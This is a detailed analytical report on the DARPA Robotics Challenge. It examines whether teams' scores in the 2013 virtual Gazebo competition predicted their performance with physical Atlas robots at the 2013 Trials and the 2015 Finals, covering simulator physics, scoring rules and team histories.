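# Does performance in a simulated robotics competition predict performance on physical robots? The DARPA Robotics Challenge as a test case

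## The three stages of the DARPA Robotics Challenge

The DARPA Robotics Challenge was a competition for disaster-response robots that ran from October 2012 to June 2015. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, organised it, funded many of the entrants and provided the prize money. The first event, in June 2013, took place entirely in simulation, where teams guided a virtual humanoid robot through three tasks. Two events with physical robots followed, in December 2013 and June 2015. Seven teams that advanced from the simulated event then competed with a physical version of the same robot. Robotics has few cases in which largely the same teams have scores on both a simulated robot and its physical version.

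### Why DARPA wanted disaster robots

The immediate reason for the challenge was the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan in March 2011. In Robohub's *DARPA’s Virtual Robotics Challenge a practical step forward on the long road* (2013), Gill Pratt, the DARPA manager who ran the challenge, argued that venting the reactors within 24 hours would have prevented the explosions. Workers tried to do this, but radiation forced them back. A robot that could walk in and open a valve might have succeeded.

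DARPA (2012) invited proposals for ground robots that could work in damaged places built for people, citing Fukushima as a recent example. It outlined eight likely tasks: driving a utility vehicle, crossing rubble, clearing debris from an entrance, opening a door, climbing an industrial ladder, breaking through a concrete panel with a power tool, closing a valve and replacing a pump. Connecting a fire hose later replaced the pump task. The robot did not have to be humanoid, but stairs, door handles and steering wheels are designed for human bodies, and many entrants chose a roughly human form.

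### Three events and four ways in

| Stage | Date | Place | Robot | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual stage (the Virtual Robotics Challenge) | 17–21 June 2013 | Online, in the Gazebo simulator | Simulated Atlas | Three tasks, five runs of each |
| Trials | 20–21 December 2013 | Homestead, Florida | Real Atlas, or a team's own robot | Eight separate tasks |
| Finals | 5–6 June 2015 | Pomona, California | Upgraded Atlas, or a team's own robot | Eight tasks on one course |

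DARPA first planned to hold the Finals in December 2014, the date given in the draft of its *Virtual Robotics Challenge Rules* (2012). Postponing them extended the interval between the virtual stage and the last physical event to almost two years, a long time for software under constant development.

Teams could enter through one of four tracks. Track A teams built their own robot and wrote its software with DARPA funding, and Track D teams did the same at their own expense. Teams in Tracks B and C wrote only software, with DARPA funding in Track B and without it in Track C. *DARPA Robotics Challenge From Trials to Finals* (Pratt, 2014) counted 11 teams in Track B and 115 in Track C. Only 26 of these teams qualified for the virtual stage.

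DARPA barred Track A teams from the virtual stage. SCHAFT, the Japanese company that won the Trials, and KAIST, the South Korean university team that won the Finals, brought their own robots and did not take the virtual test. The June 2013 ranking therefore compares software teams only with one another, not with teams that built other robots.

DARPA had a practical reason to begin in simulation, since an Atlas robot cost about a million dollars and the agency planned to give away six. A virtual contest allowed programmers without a robot to compete and helped DARPA choose who should get one. In Robohub's *DARPA's legacy* (2015), the agency said it would supply robots to the teams with the best software to control them. That plan makes sense only if doing well with a simulated robot is a fair sign of being able to use a real one.

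In its 2012 solicitation, DARPA also compared the simulator to SPICE, the program engineers use to test integrated circuits before manufacture. It hoped companies would use the simulator to try out robot designs at little cost and with "high confidence in the results". DARPA said it would check the simulator's models against a physical test-bed.

### The simulator, the robot and the people

A robot simulator is a program that takes the place of a robot and its surroundings. It stores a description of the robot (the mass of each limb, the range of each joint, the position of each camera) and of the scene around it. In each small time step, the simulator receives joint commands from a team's software, calculates the resulting forces, moves every object and produces the readings that the robot's sensors would give from the new position. The team's software uses those readings to compute its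 next commands. The part of the simulator that calculates motion, contact and friction is the physics engine.

People have to choose the numbers that go into these calculations. In the virtual stage, these numbers included the springiness of the seat the robot climbed onto and the friction between its hands and the steering wheel, according to Popular Science's *From DARPA, A Virtual Tool To Revolutionize Robotics*. If the numbers or equations are wrong, a motion that works in simulation can fail on the physical robot. Roboticists call the resulting difference in behaviour the sim-to-real gap.

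DARPA paid the Open Source Robotics Foundation, a non-profit organisation in California, to extend Gazebo, an existing free simulator. Popular Science reported the sum as $6 million over three years, enough for ten full-time programmers. The new version had to run in real time, because people would be directing the robot as it moved. It also had to accept the same commands as a physical robot, which made it plausible that software written for the simulator could later drive hardware. DARPA required the simulated sensor data only to be similar to real data, so a physical robot's sensors could still behave in ways the simulator had not shown.

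The hardware was Atlas, a hydraulic humanoid that Boston Dynamics built for the challenge. It stood six feet two inches tall (1.88 metres), weighed 330 pounds (150 kilograms) and had 28 powered joints. Its head carried stereo cameras and a laser scanner. DARPA unveiled the robot in July 2013 and called it a "physical shell" for the teams' software (DARPA, 2013). At the time, a tether connected Atlas to its power supply and an outside computer. DARPA's *Atlas Robot Debuts* records that Boston Dynamics later moved the power on board, added wireless communication and strengthened the limbs. The Atlas used in the Finals therefore differed somewhat from the one used in the Trials, and differed more from the simulated model that teams had practised on in 2013.

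Human operators directed all of these robots from a distance, seeing the scene only through the robot's sensors. DARPA deliberately slowed the communications link or limited its bandwidth to imitate conditions after a disaster. Each team chose how closely to control its robot. An operator could place each foot and hand, which is called teleoperation. The operator could also send a command such as "open door" and let the robot work out the movements, which IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA VRC Challenge Results* explains is called supervised autonomy. The poorer the link, the more a team gained from supervised autonomy.

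An entry was therefore a system of software, robot and operators, and its score reflected how well all three worked together. Atkeson, Benzun and colleagues (2018) concluded in *What happened at the DARPA robotics challenge finals* that reducing operator errors was the most cost-effective way to improve a robot's performance. Calm, well-drilled operators would presumably have helped a team both in the simulator and on the physical course, whatever the quality of the physics engine.

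### What the organisers expected, and what "predict" can mean

Before any team had touched a real Atlas, Brian Gerkey, who headed the Open Source Robotics Foundation, said that teams should be able to take their simulation software and "run it almost unchanged on the physical robot" (Pellerin, 2013, *DARPA Competitors Develop Robots for Disaster Response*). The better-known wording, "virtually unchanged", is Robohub's paraphrase. Gerkey accepted that this would test the simulator: "That will actually be the test of how well we've done here".

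Others at the time differed on how easily work in the simulator would transfer to a physical robot. Popular Science reported that a programmer could work out in Gazebo how to make a robot climb a ladder, then load the code into the machine and watch it climb. DARPA expected the teams' algorithms to transfer "with minor tuning", though Pratt added in the same announcement that the simulator "wasn't quite the same as handling an actual, physical robot". Michael Gennert of Worcester Polytechnic Institute, whose team had just come second, told WPI (2013) that the real work was only beginning.

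These statements run together several claims that can be true or false separately. To say that a simulated test predicts physical performance can mean any of the following:

- **Ranking:** competitors who do better in simulation also do better on hardware, so the order holds.
- **Score:** from a competitor's simulated result, one can calculate roughly what it will score on hardware.
- **Pass:** a system that succeeds at a task in simulation will succeed at it on hardware.

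Simulation can predict how teams will rank on real robots without predicting whether they will meet a required standard, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose three teams complete 90, 80 and 70 per cent of their runs in simulation, and 45, 40 and 35 per cent on real robots. The ranking is the same, and anyone who knows that results halve on hardware can also forecast the scores. But if a buyer requires 60 per cent, all three teams pass in simulation and fail on hardware. If the hardware results were instead 85, 88 and 91 per cent, all three teams would pass in both settings, but their ranking would be reversed.

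Different people need different kinds of prediction. To hand out six robots, DARPA needed the virtual ranking to hold only well enough to separate stronger teams from weaker ones. Gazebo's developers later claimed this kind of success on the project's site, saying that the virtual stage had identified the most capable software teams (Gazebo, 2015). Gerkey at one point promised something closer to a score forecast. *DARPA Challenge* (Wait, 2013) quotes him as saying that software should transfer to the physical robot and give similar results there, although Wait inserted the word "performance" in the quotation. Forecasting scores would have required a way to convert between scales, because the Trials had a maximum of 32 points, the Finals had 8, and the virtual stage had its own scoring system. The operator of a damaged power plant has little use for rankings or converted scores and needs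 to know whether a particular robot will pass a particular task, such as closing a valve.

Gerkey's "almost unchanged" is a claim about how much code survives the move from the simulator to the physical robot, so strictly it is none of the three. A team could rewrite all its code and still finish in the same place because it has good engineers, or keep every line and see its robot fall at the first step. The physical events could not test the claim directly either, because every team kept working on its software, and the judges at the Trials scored the December version rather than the June one. The teams first saw the physical Atlas at Boston Dynamics on 8 July 2013 and had until late December to prepare, and Pratt expected all of them to keep refining their algorithms in that time.

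### From nine qualifiers to seven Atlas teams

Comparing the stages requires matching teams across them, which is hard to do by name. DARPA (2013) named nine teams whose members would advance from the virtual stage, although it had budgeted for six. The extra places came from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which finished fifth but already had a Track A team with its own robot, RoboSimian. JPL merged its two efforts and gave up most of what it had won.

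JPL's Atlas and some of its funding went to TROOPER, a Lockheed Martin team that had finished eighth. Another part of the funding went to a new team formed by Team K of Japan, which had finished seventh, and Case Western University of Cleveland, which had finished ninth. Hong Kong University donated an Atlas to the new team, which competed as HKU. TORC, which had finished sixth, was a partnership of TORC Robotics, the Technical University of Darmstadt and Virginia Tech. It competed in the later events as Team ViGIR.

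| Place in virtual stage | Name in June 2013 | Name at the Trials | Name at the Finals | Robot at both physical events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Team IHMC | IHMC Robotics | IHMC Robotics | Atlas |
| 2 | WPI Robotics Engineering C Squad (WRECS) | WRECS | WPI-CMU | Atlas |
| 3 | MIT | MIT | MIT | Atlas |
| 4 | TRACLabs | TRACLabs | TRACLabs | Atlas |
| 5 | JPL / UCSB / Caltech | RoboSimian | RoboSimian | RoboSimian |
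| 6 | TORC | ViGIR | ViGIR | Atlas |
| 7 | Team K | HKU | HKU | Atlas |
| 8 | TROOPER | TROOPER | TROOPER | Atlas |
| 9 | Case Western | HKU | HKU | Atlas |

Six teams are easy to follow through the table because each has one virtual result and used an Atlas at both physical events. HKU has two virtual results, and there is no obvious way to combine them. JPL has a virtual result on Atlas but used a different robot at the physical events, so its results cannot help show whether the simulated Atlas resembled the real one.

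Even the teams that clearly continued from the simulated competition to the finals changed members. By the time DARPA (2015) published its list of finalists, the Worcester team had Carnegie Mellon University as a partner, and Oregon State University had joined ViGIR. Two of ViGIR's original members, Darmstadt and Virginia Tech, were by then also fielding separate teams, Hector and Valor. The list names only the University of Hong Kong for HKU and omits Team K and Case Western, the two groups that had earned the team's place in the simulated competition.

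## How the virtual competition tested the teams

Before the mergers, all the teams took the same test during one week of June 2013. Each of the fifteen runs was worth up to four points, for a maximum score of 60. These runs provide the only simulation data for comparison with the physical events. The strength of the scores as evidence depends on how the runs worked and on the simulated physics, which was rough in places.

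### One run from start to finish

Each team had its own copy of the Gazebo simulator, running on a dedicated machine in a data centre. Other machines there ran the team's control software, which read the simulated sensors, kept the robot balanced and carried out its movements. The operators worked from the team's own premises, anywhere in the world, and all data to and from them passed through a router. DARPA's *Virtual Robotics Challenge Technical Guide* (2012) sets out this arrangement in draft. *CloudSim* (Boyer, Agüero and Gerkey, 2013) describes the software that started these machines on demand and measured and limited the operators' traffic. *Inside the Virtual Robotics Challenge* (Aguero, Koenig and colleagues, 2015) presents the whole framework as a response to the demands of a real-time competition.

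Splitting the control software from the operators made sense because a walking robot needs corrections many times a second, which no operator on a slow link could make. The winning team, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), used a controller that received sensor readings 1,000 times a second and returned joint torques 200 times a second, according to the institute's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017).

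DARPA's *Members of Top Nine Software Teams Move Forward* (2013) gives the operators' link a round-trip delay of 500 milliseconds and a total data allowance that fell from 900 megabits in the easiest runs to 60 in the hardest. Over the maximum run time of 30 minutes, 60 megabits averages about 33 kilobits a second, roughly the speed of an old dial-up modem. DARPA's draft guide had also planned lost packets and complete dropouts of up to five seconds, but in *Human-Robot Teaming for Rescue Missions* (2014), Kohlbrecher, Romay and colleagues, who belonged to Team ViGIR (TORC in the June results), remember good connectivity with a strict data limit.

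IHMC reported that one small camera image a second, at the lowest quality, took 10 kilobits a second, and that changes to a three-dimensional map built from laser scans took another 10 to 20. Teams had even less bandwidth for commands to the robot, with the tightest limit at 64 bits a second. IHMC encoded the target position and orientation of a hand or foot in about that many bits, so its operator could send about one such command a second. Tedrake, Fallon and colleagues (2014) report in *A Summary of Team MIT's Approach to the Virtual Robotics Challenge* that MIT's team compressed the plans it sent to the robot by more than 30 to 1.

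In a walking run, IHMC's operator looked at a height map of the ground and dragged a ring to the spot where the robot should go. The interface then drew proposed footprints, coloured by how likely each was to make the robot fall. The operator moved the risky ones and sent the plan to the control software, which walked the robot along it and kept it balanced automatically.

Under the draft rules, the clock started when the robot left its starting box and stopped when the robot finished the task or after 30 minutes. DARPA expected a run to take about ten minutes. A team whose software crashed could restart it, but the clock kept running and the robot stayed where it was. After the run, software computed the score from the recording.

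### Three tasks and up to four points a run

In the driving task, the robot had to climb into a Polaris utility vehicle, drive along a road with obstacles, get out and cross a finishing line. In the walking task, it had to cross a mud pit, hills and a field of debris. In the hose task, it had to pick up a hose from a table, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve.

DARPA would have liked to simulate everything it planned for the physical events, but according to a footnote in the draft rules, this would have taken too much time and effort. Hsu and Peters, who worked on the simulator, write in *Extending Open Dynamics Engine for the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge* (2014) that the choice of tasks also had to account for how hard each one was to simulate accurately with standard equations of motion and a simple law of friction. The virtual competition had no ladders, doors or power tools, so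 its scores gave no direct evidence of how well teams would handle them.

DARPA planned to change the conditions from run to run by moving objects and altering friction, the robot's starting position and the communications limits. Every team was to get the same five configurations of each task, so differences between two teams' scores could not come from one of them getting easier configurations. The simulator's developers randomised the order in which teams attempted the tasks, and under the draft rules, a team could be disqualified for disclosing the settings during the competition.

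DARPA changed the scoring between the draft rules and the event. In November 2012 it planned to score each run by the percentage of the distance, or of the turns needed to fasten the hose, that the robot completed, and to count a team's best four runs out of five. By June 2013, according to *Overview of Team ViGIR's Approach to the Virtual Robotics Challenge* (Kohlbrecher, Conner and colleagues, 2013), a run earned up to four points depending on how much of the task the robot completed. The totals for IHMC and ViGIR include all five runs of each task, so DARPA had dropped the best-four rule.

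The draft rules had two tie-breaks for teams that completed the same amount of the tasks. The team whose operators had exchanged less data with the robot's software would rank higher, because DARPA treated data volume as a proxy for autonomy. If the teams were still tied, the faster one would win. The nine totals that DARPA published are all different, so neither tie-break can have decided the order among those teams. Their ranking reflects how much of the tasks they completed within the limits, and finishing sooner or using less data did not improve it.

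The virtual competition penalised falls lightly. To discourage crashes that would damage a real machine, the draft rules gave a run zero points if the robot's centre of mass exceeded a set acceleration three times. A single fall stayed under that limit. IHMC's simulated Atlas fell on the hills in one walking run, stood up and scored all four points.

### How Gazebo calculated contact and friction

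For the virtual stage, Gazebo used the Open Dynamics Engine (ODE), a free physics engine. ODE treats a robot as a collection of rigid bodies, each of which could in principle move and turn in any direction, and then adds constraints. A joint constraint holds a forearm to an upper arm. A contact constraint stops a foot from sinking into the floor. Hsu and Peters write the resulting problem, in slightly simplified notation, as

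M (dv/dt) = E + Jᵀλ, with Jv = 0 at joints and Jv ≥ 0 at contacts.

Here v is the velocities of all the bodies, M is their masses and inertias, and E is the known influences, such as gravity and the joint torques that a team's software commands. J describes which movements the constraints forbid. The unknown is λ, the strength of the force at every joint and point of contact. The engine must find these forces together, because a change in the load on one foot alters the load on the ankle, the knee and the other foot.

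ODE can solve the problem by repeated approximation, using a method called projected Gauss-Seidel. It goes through the constraints one at a time, adjusts each force using the latest values of the others, and then starts another round. More rounds make the forces more accurate but take longer. Hsu and Peters found that about 50 rounds per time step gave a near-optimal compromise between accuracy and speed for a walking Atlas. Using more than about 250 rounds improved accuracy but slowed the simulation to roughly 0.4 times real time.

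Stopping the solver early left visible errors. The simulated robot's feet crept across the floor while it stood still, and its fingers vibrated against an object until it slipped out of the hand. The developers reduced both problems by solving the friction forces last with ten extra rounds, smoothing the contact forces from one round to the next, and damping the finger joints. They also changed how ODE separated overlapping bodies. The standard method added energy each time, so a box placed partly inside the floor would shoot upwards. The new method moved the bodies apart without adding to their speed.

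Friction needed a shortcut of its own. In the usual textbook law, the friction on a foot can reach a fixed multiple μ of the force pressing it to the ground, in whatever direction the foot tends to slide. ODE instead splits friction along two perpendicular axes and limits each separately:

|f₁| ≤ μ₁fₙ and |f₂| ≤ μ₂fₙ,

where fₙ is the pressing force. Suppose both multiples are 0.5 and the pressing force is 100 newtons. By the textbook law, friction can resist up to 50 newtons in any direction. ODE allows 50 newtons along each axis at once, which adds up to about 71 newtons on the diagonal. A simulated foot could therefore grip about 40 per cent better in some directions than in others, for no physical reason. Hsu and Peters accepted the distortion because the calculation was much faster.

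*Gazebo in the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge* (2016), a slide presentation on the simulator, sets out the priorities behind such choices. The engine had to "just work", which meant staying stable with 10 to 40 simultaneous contacts, whatever torques a team applied and however the robot landed, and running close to real time. It had to be accurate enough for the robot to complete the tasks. These priorities are sensible for a contest, because a simulation that becomes unstable during a run spoils the result, whereas a slightly wrong friction force affects every team. They are more questionable for predicting performance on hardware, because an error that every team shares still favours the teams whose methods happen to suit it.

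Even with these reductions in computation, the simulation ran slower than real time on the competition machines. The presentation gives its speed as a real-time factor, the number of simulated seconds that pass in one real second.

| Activity | Points of contact | Gaming desktop | Competition cloud machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | about 8 | 1.15 | 0.75 |
| Grasping | about 20 to 40 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

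When the simulation ran at 0.75 times real speed, a one-second step took about 1.3 seconds to watch, so operators had a little more time to think than they would have had with a physical robot making the same movement. The organisers had switched cloud providers at the last minute, from Amazon to SoftLayer, because delays on Amazon's machines were unpredictable. To absorb network delays, the developers built in an adjustable pause during which the simulation could wait for commands, which a physical robot cannot do in mid-stride.

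### The hose, the mud and the simulated Atlas

Some interactions were too fine or too slow to calculate from contact forces, so the developers replaced them with special models. The thread of a fire hose, for example, involves surfaces about a millimetre apart. When a team aligned the coupling closely enough with the pipe, the simulator created a screw joint between them, and the robot only had to turn the coupling in the right direction. The hose task therefore tested alignment and turning, but not getting the thread to catch. The developers modelled mud as a drag force on anything moving through it. They modelled the vehicle's seat as a rigid block and added a layer of artificial damping on top because the robot kept moving on the seat.

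The developers also simplified Atlas itself. They had the masses, shapes and limits of the robot's parts from Boston Dynamics, but no details of its hydraulics. They modelled each joint as a simple hinge with independent limits on torque and speed, although real actuators generally deliver less torque as they move faster. They left out static friction, the resistance a joint must overcome before it starts to move, and instead used damping that increased with speed. Hsu and Peters describe the strength of this damping as a "back of the envelope" estimate.

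Some of the simulated Atlas's physical properties were also changed to help the solver. The inertias of the bodies on either side of the robot's ankle differed by a factor of about 9,000, and a mismatch that large makes the solver converge very slowly. To reduce it, the simulator moved some inertia from one body to the other at every time step, in the directions in which the joint cannot turn. Hsu and Peters noted that this could alter the behaviour of fast-spinning parts, but they saw no sign of trouble during the competition. IHMC similarly recalls that some inertias were kept realistic where possible and raised where the simulation would otherwise have become unstable.

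### What was easier than reality, and what was harder

Kohlbrecher and colleagues, writing after ViGIR had begun work on a real Atlas, listed what the simulation had spared them:

- Sensor noise was low and more predictable than on hardware.
- The friction models were simple.
- Nobody had to calibrate the sensors or correct for joints that reported a slightly wrong angle.
- Teams knew the environments in advance, although DARPA rearranged them between runs.
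- Teams had the dynamic model that the simulator used for Atlas.

The supplied model probably matters most for a test of control software. Many teams used controllers that calculate the torque for each joint from the robot's masses and dimensions. IHMC wrote a program to load Gazebo's description of Atlas directly into its own simulator, so its controller started with nearly the same numbers as the robot it controlled. Engineers working with a physical robot have to measure those numbers and find out which are wrong, a skill the virtual competition did not test.

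A quirk of the simulator made the driving task difficult. ViGIR found that the seat behaved like a sticky surface on which the robot slipped unpredictably whenever it worked the controls, and the robot lost its sitting posture in every run. MIT's software could plan how to enter the vehicle but could not carry out the plan, so the team used a scripted jump to throw the robot inside. The robot landed in positions from which it could not drive. IHMC's robot avoided the seat by holding its pelvis just above it and supporting itself with its left hand and left foot. IHMC had also written autonomous driving software, but the team ran short of time and encountered oddities in the simulated physics, so its operator steered with the arrow keys.

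Some driving points therefore went to teams that worked around a faulty seat. This took engineering skill, and those teams might well have solved a different problem on a physical vehicle. But their solutions were often useful only in Gazebo, as Kohlbrecher and colleagues say of ViGIR's technique for getting into the car.

The walking course also rewarded improvisation, because robots could score by crossing it in any way they managed. ViGIR relied on the organisers' walking controller, which could not cross the mud pit. A bug that appeared only during the competition also prevented the robot from walking again after a fall. ViGIR's operators sat the robot down and had it crawl backwards over the rest of the course, which earned the team 18 of the 20 points for walking. MIT combined walking with crawling and completed the course in all five runs.

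### The scores

DARPA published the results of the best nine teams.

| Place | Team | Points out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | IHMC | 52 |
| 2 | WRECS (Worcester Polytechnic Institute) | 39 |
| 3 | MIT | 34 |
| 4 | TRACLabs | 30 |
| 5 | JPL / UCSB / Caltech | 29 |
| 6 | TORC (later ViGIR) | 27 |
| 7 | Team K | 25 |
| 8 | TROOPER | 24 |
| 9 | Case Western | 23 |

Kohlbrecher and colleagues report in their 2013 overview that 26 teams qualified and 22 scored. This explains why DARPA counted 26 qualifiers, all named by IEEE Spectrum, while IHMC and MIT both describe a field of 22. The four qualifiers that didn't score either competed without earning a point or never competed. The ViGIR team wrote in a 2014 paper that 22 teams "participated", which suggests that these four never competed but doesn't settle the question. DARPA's announcement gives no scores below ninth place, so it shows only that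 the other 13 scoring teams earned at most 23 points.

IHMC and ViGIR published their results run by run.

| Task | IHMC's runs | IHMC's total | ViGIR's runs | ViGIR's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1, 1, 3, 4, 4 | 13 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 3 |
| Walking | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 20 | 4, 2, 4, 4, 4 | 18 |
| Hose | 4, 4, 4, 3, 4 | 19 | 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 | 6 |
| All | | 52 | | 27 |

Of the 25 points between the two teams, IHMC gained 13 on the hose, with its ready-made joint, ten on driving, with the vehicle's troublesome seat, and only two on walking. ViGIR's members report that the teams from third to eighth place had a similar distribution of points across the tasks, which suggests that most of them also did well at walking and badly at the rest. Walking scores were close to the maximum, so they could hardly separate the good teams.

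IHMC's driving scores also show how much one team could improve within a week. In its first run, the robot's arm caught in the back of the car and time ran out. The second run failed because of vehicle problems. In the third, the robot drove the whole course, and the last two runs earned full marks. IHMC would have looked poor at driving if only its first two runs had counted.

With only four points available, a run that succeeded partly by luck could also score the same as a clean one. IHMC's operator interface crashed during one four-point hose run, and the team could not explain its robot's fall on the hills.

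The variation between runs of each task in June gives a rough estimate of how much a team's total might change by chance if it repeated the competition. The variance of a five-run total is five times the variance of a single run. IHMC's single-run variances were 2.3 for driving, 0 for walking and 0.2 for the hose, so the variance of its total across all three tasks is 5 × 2.5 = 12.5, and the standard deviation is about 3.5 points. The same calculation gives a standard deviation of about 2.5 points for ViGIR. Both figures are uncertain because they rest on five runs per task. They may also overstate the effect of luck, because DARPA deliberately varied the difficulty and IHMC was clearly getting better at driving.

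IHMC's 13-point lead is much larger than this kind of variation. The order further down is less certain, because only seven points separate fourth place from ninth and each team in between is within one or two points of its neighbours. DARPA's cut-off for receiving a robot fell in this range, between ViGIR on 27 points and Team K on 25. ViGIR had dropped two points in a single walking run. Another run like that would have tied the two teams, and under the draft rules the one that had used less data would have received the last of the six robots.

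## How the physical events tested them

After the virtual stage, the Atlas teams competed in two physical events with different rules. At the Trials, judges scored eight tasks separately, with half an hour for each. At the Finals, robots had about an hour to complete one course of eight tasks. The rules determined how much a fall, a slow operator or a broken part could lower a team's score, and therefore how closely that score reflected the software ranked in the virtual stage.

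### One half-hour attempt at each task

Sixteen teams competed at the Trials. Seven used an Atlas and nine had built their own robots, according to Communications of the ACM. Hackaday's *DARPA Robotics Challenge Trials Wrap Up* (2013) explains that each task had three parts worth one point each, and that a robot earned a bonus point for completing the whole task without human intervention. The maximum score across the eight tasks was 32. Operators directed every robot remotely, so "intervention" meant hands-on help from the crew beside the robot.

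Each team had one half-hour slot per task. A cable supplied power and carried data. A safety line caught the robot if it fell, so the team lost time and perhaps the bonus point, but the robot was unlikely to be wrecked. The operators' connection to the robot alternated every minute between a better and a worse setting, so teams could save large transfers, such as detailed images, for the better minutes.

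DARPA published all 16 scores.

| Team | Robot | Points out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| SCHAFT | Own | 27 |
| IHMC Robotics | Atlas | 20 |
| Tartan Rescue | Own | 18 |
| MIT | Atlas | 16 |
| RoboSimian | Own | 14 |
| TRACLabs | Atlas | 11 |
| WRECS | Atlas | 11 |
| TROOPER | Atlas | 9 |
| THOR | Own | 8 |
| ViGIR | Atlas | 8 |
| KAIST | Own | 8 |
| HKU | Atlas | 3 |
| DRC-Hubo | Own | 3 |
| Chiron | Own | 0 |
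| NASA JSC | Own | 0 |
| Mojavaton | Own | 0 |

Pratt had said he would be thrilled if even one team earned half the points, and four did (DARPA, 2013). The seven Atlas teams averaged 11.1 points and the other nine averaged 8.7, so Atlas was not an obvious handicap, although three scores of zero lowered the second average.

The top eight teams could receive up to $1 million each to prepare for the Finals. TROOPER qualified with nine points and ViGIR missed out with eight. In March 2014 SCHAFT, which Google had bought, gave up its DARPA funding, and DARPA used the money to extend support to ViGIR and THOR. DARPA also made KAIST a self-funded finalist. SCHAFT later withdrew to work on a commercial product, so the winner of the Trials has no score from the Finals. HKU had to qualify again.

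### How the Atlas teams scored on each task

Three of the eight tasks, marked "virtual" in the table, had a counterpart in the virtual stage. An x means the team did not attempt the task. The breakdown is missing for TROOPER and incomplete for ViGIR.

| Team | Vehicle (virtual) | Terrain (virtual) | Hose (virtual) | Door | Debris | Wall | Valves | Ladder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
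| IHMC | x | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 20 |
| MIT | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| TRACLabs | x | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| WRECS | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| TROOPER | | | | | | | | | 9 |
| ViGIR | x | | 2 | | | | | | 8 |
| HKU | x | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The five teams with complete records earned 22 of a possible 60 points (37 per cent) on the three tasks with a virtual counterpart, and 39 of 100 on the other five. Having done a version of a task in simulation gave no visible advantage, but this is weak evidence because the tasks differed so much in difficulty. The teams did best by far at closing three valves, which had not been a separate task in June.

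Tasks with the same name were also only partly alike. In the simulator, the robot first had to climb into the vehicle. At the Trials, it had to drive the vehicle and get out. Few Atlas teams tried the Trials task. DARPA named WRECS the best team at it, ranking teams by points and then speed. WRECS scored one point, so no team in the competition can have scored higher on that task.

The terrain at Homestead included cinder blocks, whereas the virtual course had mud and hills that a robot could cross by crawling.

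In the hose task, the robot had to carry a hose past a series of points and attach it to a wye, a Y-shaped pipe fitting (Vision Systems Design, *Google’s Schaft humanoid robot wins DARPA Robotics Challenge*). IHMC earned all four points, while MIT, TRACLabs, WRECS and ViGIR each earned two. A photograph in TORC Robotics' *Team ViGIR* (2015) shows ViGIR's robot trying to attach the hose after earning its two points. The other three teams may well have stopped at the same step. If so, all four failed at the step that Gazebo's ready-made screw joint had simplified.

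On the ladder, a robot's body limited what any software could achieve. SCHAFT and KAIST earned four points each, and no Atlas team with a complete record earned more than two. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues observed in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* that robots able to walk with their knees pointing backwards did very well on the ladder, while Atlas, which could not, had a lot of trouble. Because all the Atlas teams shared this limit, their scores were more alike, which made differences in their software harder to detect.

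Teams had five attempts at each task in the virtual stage but only one in the Trials. If attempts at a task vary independently and by similar amounts, averaging five of them reduces the random error by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. If only the first run had counted in the virtual stage, IHMC would have scored one point for driving. Adding up scores from eight tasks cancels some of this luck in a team's total, but a low score on any one task may reflect only bad luck in a single half-hour attempt.

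ViGIR's experience shows how much a team's result could depend on a few days. Its robot arrived in Florida with a failing hip, which Boston Dynamics replaced the night before the competition. The robot took its first successful step there an hour before the team's first event. The team had skipped the vehicle task to concentrate on handling objects, and had practised the wall task with the wrong cutting tool. During the door task, the robot fell because the operators had been switching roles and lost track of its situation. ViGIR finished one point behind TROOPER.

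### New partners and a rebuilt robot

The Finals came eighteen months later, and by then both the teams and the robot had changed. By June 2014 DARPA was listing WRECS as WPI-CMU, a new name reflecting its partnership with Carnegie Mellon University. The two groups had apparently worked together before that, since Atkeson and other Carnegie Mellon researchers co-wrote the Worcester team's paper on the Trials.

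ViGIR added Cornell University, to work on automatically generated robot behaviours, and the University of Hannover, to work on control. Uncertain funding and a move to a new laboratory had kept its robot out of use until 19 June 2014. Hector built its own entry on ViGIR's software, and Valor adopted the software's high-level planning and operator interface. The three teams used different robots. At the Finals, ViGIR scored three points, Hector one and Valor none, despite the shared software. The robots may not account for all of the difference, because the teams also had different operators and preparation.

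Boston Dynamics meanwhile took the Atlas robots back and rebuilt them to run without a cable. The new version, Atlas Unplugged, carried a battery and three extra computers for processing sensor data. Its new electric arms had seven joints instead of six, which made it much easier to find a posture that put the hand where the operator wanted it. The arms also needed new control settings, and the software interface changed.

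ViGIR received its partly rebuilt robot on 21 February 2015, about six weeks late. The new arms arrived on 24 March, and the last hardware upgrade came on 1 June, at the competition site. The team first ran the robot on battery power two days before the Finals. ViGIR had less than four months with the rebuilt robot and about ten weeks with its new arms, although DARPA's calendar shows 18 months of preparation.

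### One course in one hour

The Finals course had eight tasks worth a point each: driving the vehicle, getting out of it, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall, a surprise task, crossing rubble and climbing stairs. Unlike the Trials, the Finals gave no partial credit. The surprise task was to operate a switch on the first day and move a plug on the second, according to Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust*. Teams learned what it would be only the day before. According to The Robot Report, a robot could earn the rubble point by crossing either uneven terrain or loose debris, and could use bypass lanes to skip some tasks.

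DARPA had announced in 2014 that the robots would have no power cord, safety line or wired link. It also planned to forbid physical help, so that a fallen robot would have to get up on its own, but it relaxed this rule before the event. A crew could rescue its robot and start again in exchange for a ten-minute penalty, during which the clock kept running. Some teams planned to take the penalty. ViGIR had not developed a way for Atlas to climb out of the vehicle, so the team drove to the finish line, requested a reset and had the crew lift the robot out. MIT, whose software was built for harder conditions, complained in *Assisted Perception, Planning and Control for Remote Mobility and Dexterous Manipulation* (2017) that DARPA kept changing the rules to accommodate weaker technology.

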